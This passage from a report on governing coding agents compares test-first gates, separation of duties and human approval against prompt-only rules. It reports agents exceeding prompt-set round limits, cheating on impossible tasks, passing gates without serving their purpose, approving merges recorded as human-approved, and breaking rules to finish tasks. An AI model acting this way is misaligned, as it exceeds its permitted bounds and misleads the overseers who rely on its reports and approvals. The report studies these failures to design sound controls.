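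This invented example follows the system's steps. An online shop wants to offer free shipping on orders of $50 or more and charge $5 for shipping smaller ones.

| Phase | What the model proposes | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A test that should fail, followed by code that should make it pass | Starts with the test |
| Test | A test that shipping costs nothing on a $50 order and $5 on a $49 order | Confirms that the proposal changes only test files, saves it and runs it. The test fails because the shipping function doesn't exist, so the coding phase can begin |
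| Code | A function that makes shipping free above $50 | Checks and saves the function, then runs the test, which fails for the $50 order |
| Repair | The same function with "above $50" changed to "$50 or more" | Saves the repair and runs the test, which passes |
| Tidy | A named setting in place of the number 50 | Runs all the tests again and keeps the change because they pass. If any had failed, it would have restored the earlier version |

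The engine allows at most three repairs. It stops sooner if the same failure occurs twice in a row, if a repair changes nothing, or if the model repeats an earlier attempt.

If the model proposed the shipping function before the test, the engine would not save the function. The order of the steps therefore doesn't depend on whether the model remembers a rule or agrees with it. But a typing error can also make a test fail, so a failing test isn't always useful.

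Hasanli and colleagues acknowledge that their system still enforces most of its principles through prompts and that the engine verifies only some. They report impressions from early trials but no measured results, so nobody knows yet whether the system produces better software or how often a good change gets stuck.

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) makes a similar distinction, dividing frameworks for coding agents into those that persuade the agent with instructions, those that prepare a detailed plan and trust the agent to follow it, and those with controls the agent can't edit. Consort, Hartman's own framework, is of the third kind. A fixed program chooses the next step, a person approves each important decision, and the agent can't change the tests while it works on the code they check. Hartman hasn't yet tested the claim that these controls make the code easier to maintain.

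Some evidence suggests that fixed controls constrain agents more reliably than instructions do. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and co-workers in which pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code in a loop. When only the prompt limited the number of rounds, the agents exceeded the limit, in one case running 67 rounds instead of 30. When a program enforced the limits, the loop completed about as many files as a more elaborate group of agents, at about a third of the cost per file.

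Tight gates probably suit agents better than people. Hasanli and colleagues chose principles that programmers often abandon because the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later. An agent has no free time to protect and doesn't get annoyed when software makes it repeat a step. A programmer whose editor refused to save code until a test had failed would probably turn the check off, especially during a quick experiment.

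But agents also meet situations that nobody foresaw, so the main lesson of the 1990s applies to them too. An agent that can't pass a gate needs a way to stop and ask a person for help. Without that option, it may keep trying until it finds an answer that passes the gate but doesn't serve its purpose. GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible tasks when it could ask for help.

### Separation of duties

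Separation of duties means that nobody controls both a piece of work and the decision to accept it. The author submits a change, someone else reviews it, and the system checks that they are different parties. If the reviewer refuses or doesn't respond, the change waits. Google's required review works this way.

Sole maintainers can't use this design, and rubber-stamp approvals can turn it into a formality in larger projects.

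With agents, it is harder to establish that the reviewer is really a second party. Abdo and Brom's reviewer was a separate session that couldn't edit files. In the four projects with surviving review reports, it reported a defect serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 first reviews, although nobody checked how many of those defects were real. But 39 of the 81 recorded review requests included the orchestrator's account of the work, such as a claim that it had fixed earlier problems. The reviewer also generally ran on the same model, so it may have had the same blind spots.

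It also matters who the second party is. At the startup that Manji studied, only an agent had approved 71 of the 263 merges that passed the review gate, though the platform had recorded a person's approval.

The safest arrangement for a risky change is probably for an agent to write it, a server the agent can't alter to run the tests, and a person to approve it through an account no agent can use. A team should reserve this for steps where a violation could do serious harm, because requiring it for every spelling fix would waste the reviewer's attention.

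### What a gate can't check

A gate can check that a test failed before the code existed and passed afterwards, and it can record that a person approved the change. It can't check whether the test covers what the customer needs or whether the approver understood the change. Stricter checks such as mutation testing help, but someone still has to decide what the software is supposed to do.

A team can enforce some restraint rules by limiting access. For example, if an agent must never release software, the team can withhold the password that a release requires, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

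Other restraint rules leave nothing to inspect. If a project bans AI-written changes and an agent submits nothing, the agent may have read the ban and declined, or it may have failed to solve the problem, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A rule to ask a person when a request is unclear is just as hard to enforce, because a program would have to detect that the request was unclear when the agent had missed it.

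For such rules, a team depends mostly on how the model behaves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft puts human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Agents did not do this in the experiments where they could finish only by breaking a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it. Microsoft plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

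### Matching the design to the rule

Nobody seems to have tested all five designs on the same people and agents, so the matches below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Kind of rule | For people | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| A step that software can do, such as formatting code or running tests | Automate it and put a gate before the merge | The same, with immediate feedback during the session |
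| Disclosing AI help | A question in the pull request form | Have the harness add the disclosure automatically |
| Order of work, such as writing the test first | Training and feedback, with freedom to experiment | A gate that refuses code until a test has failed, and a way to ask for help |
| Approval of a risky change | Review by a second person, with recorded emergency exceptions | Approval by a person, with no power for the agent to approve its own work or grant exceptions |
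| Quality of tests and reviews | Inspect a sample of finished work and discuss it | Stricter automatic checks, plus a sample inspected by people |
| A forbidden action that requires access | Limit access and record emergency use | Withhold access |
| Declining, stopping or asking when unsure | A written rule, training and an easy way to raise problems | A written rule, an easy way to stop, suitable model training and a sample of logs read by people |
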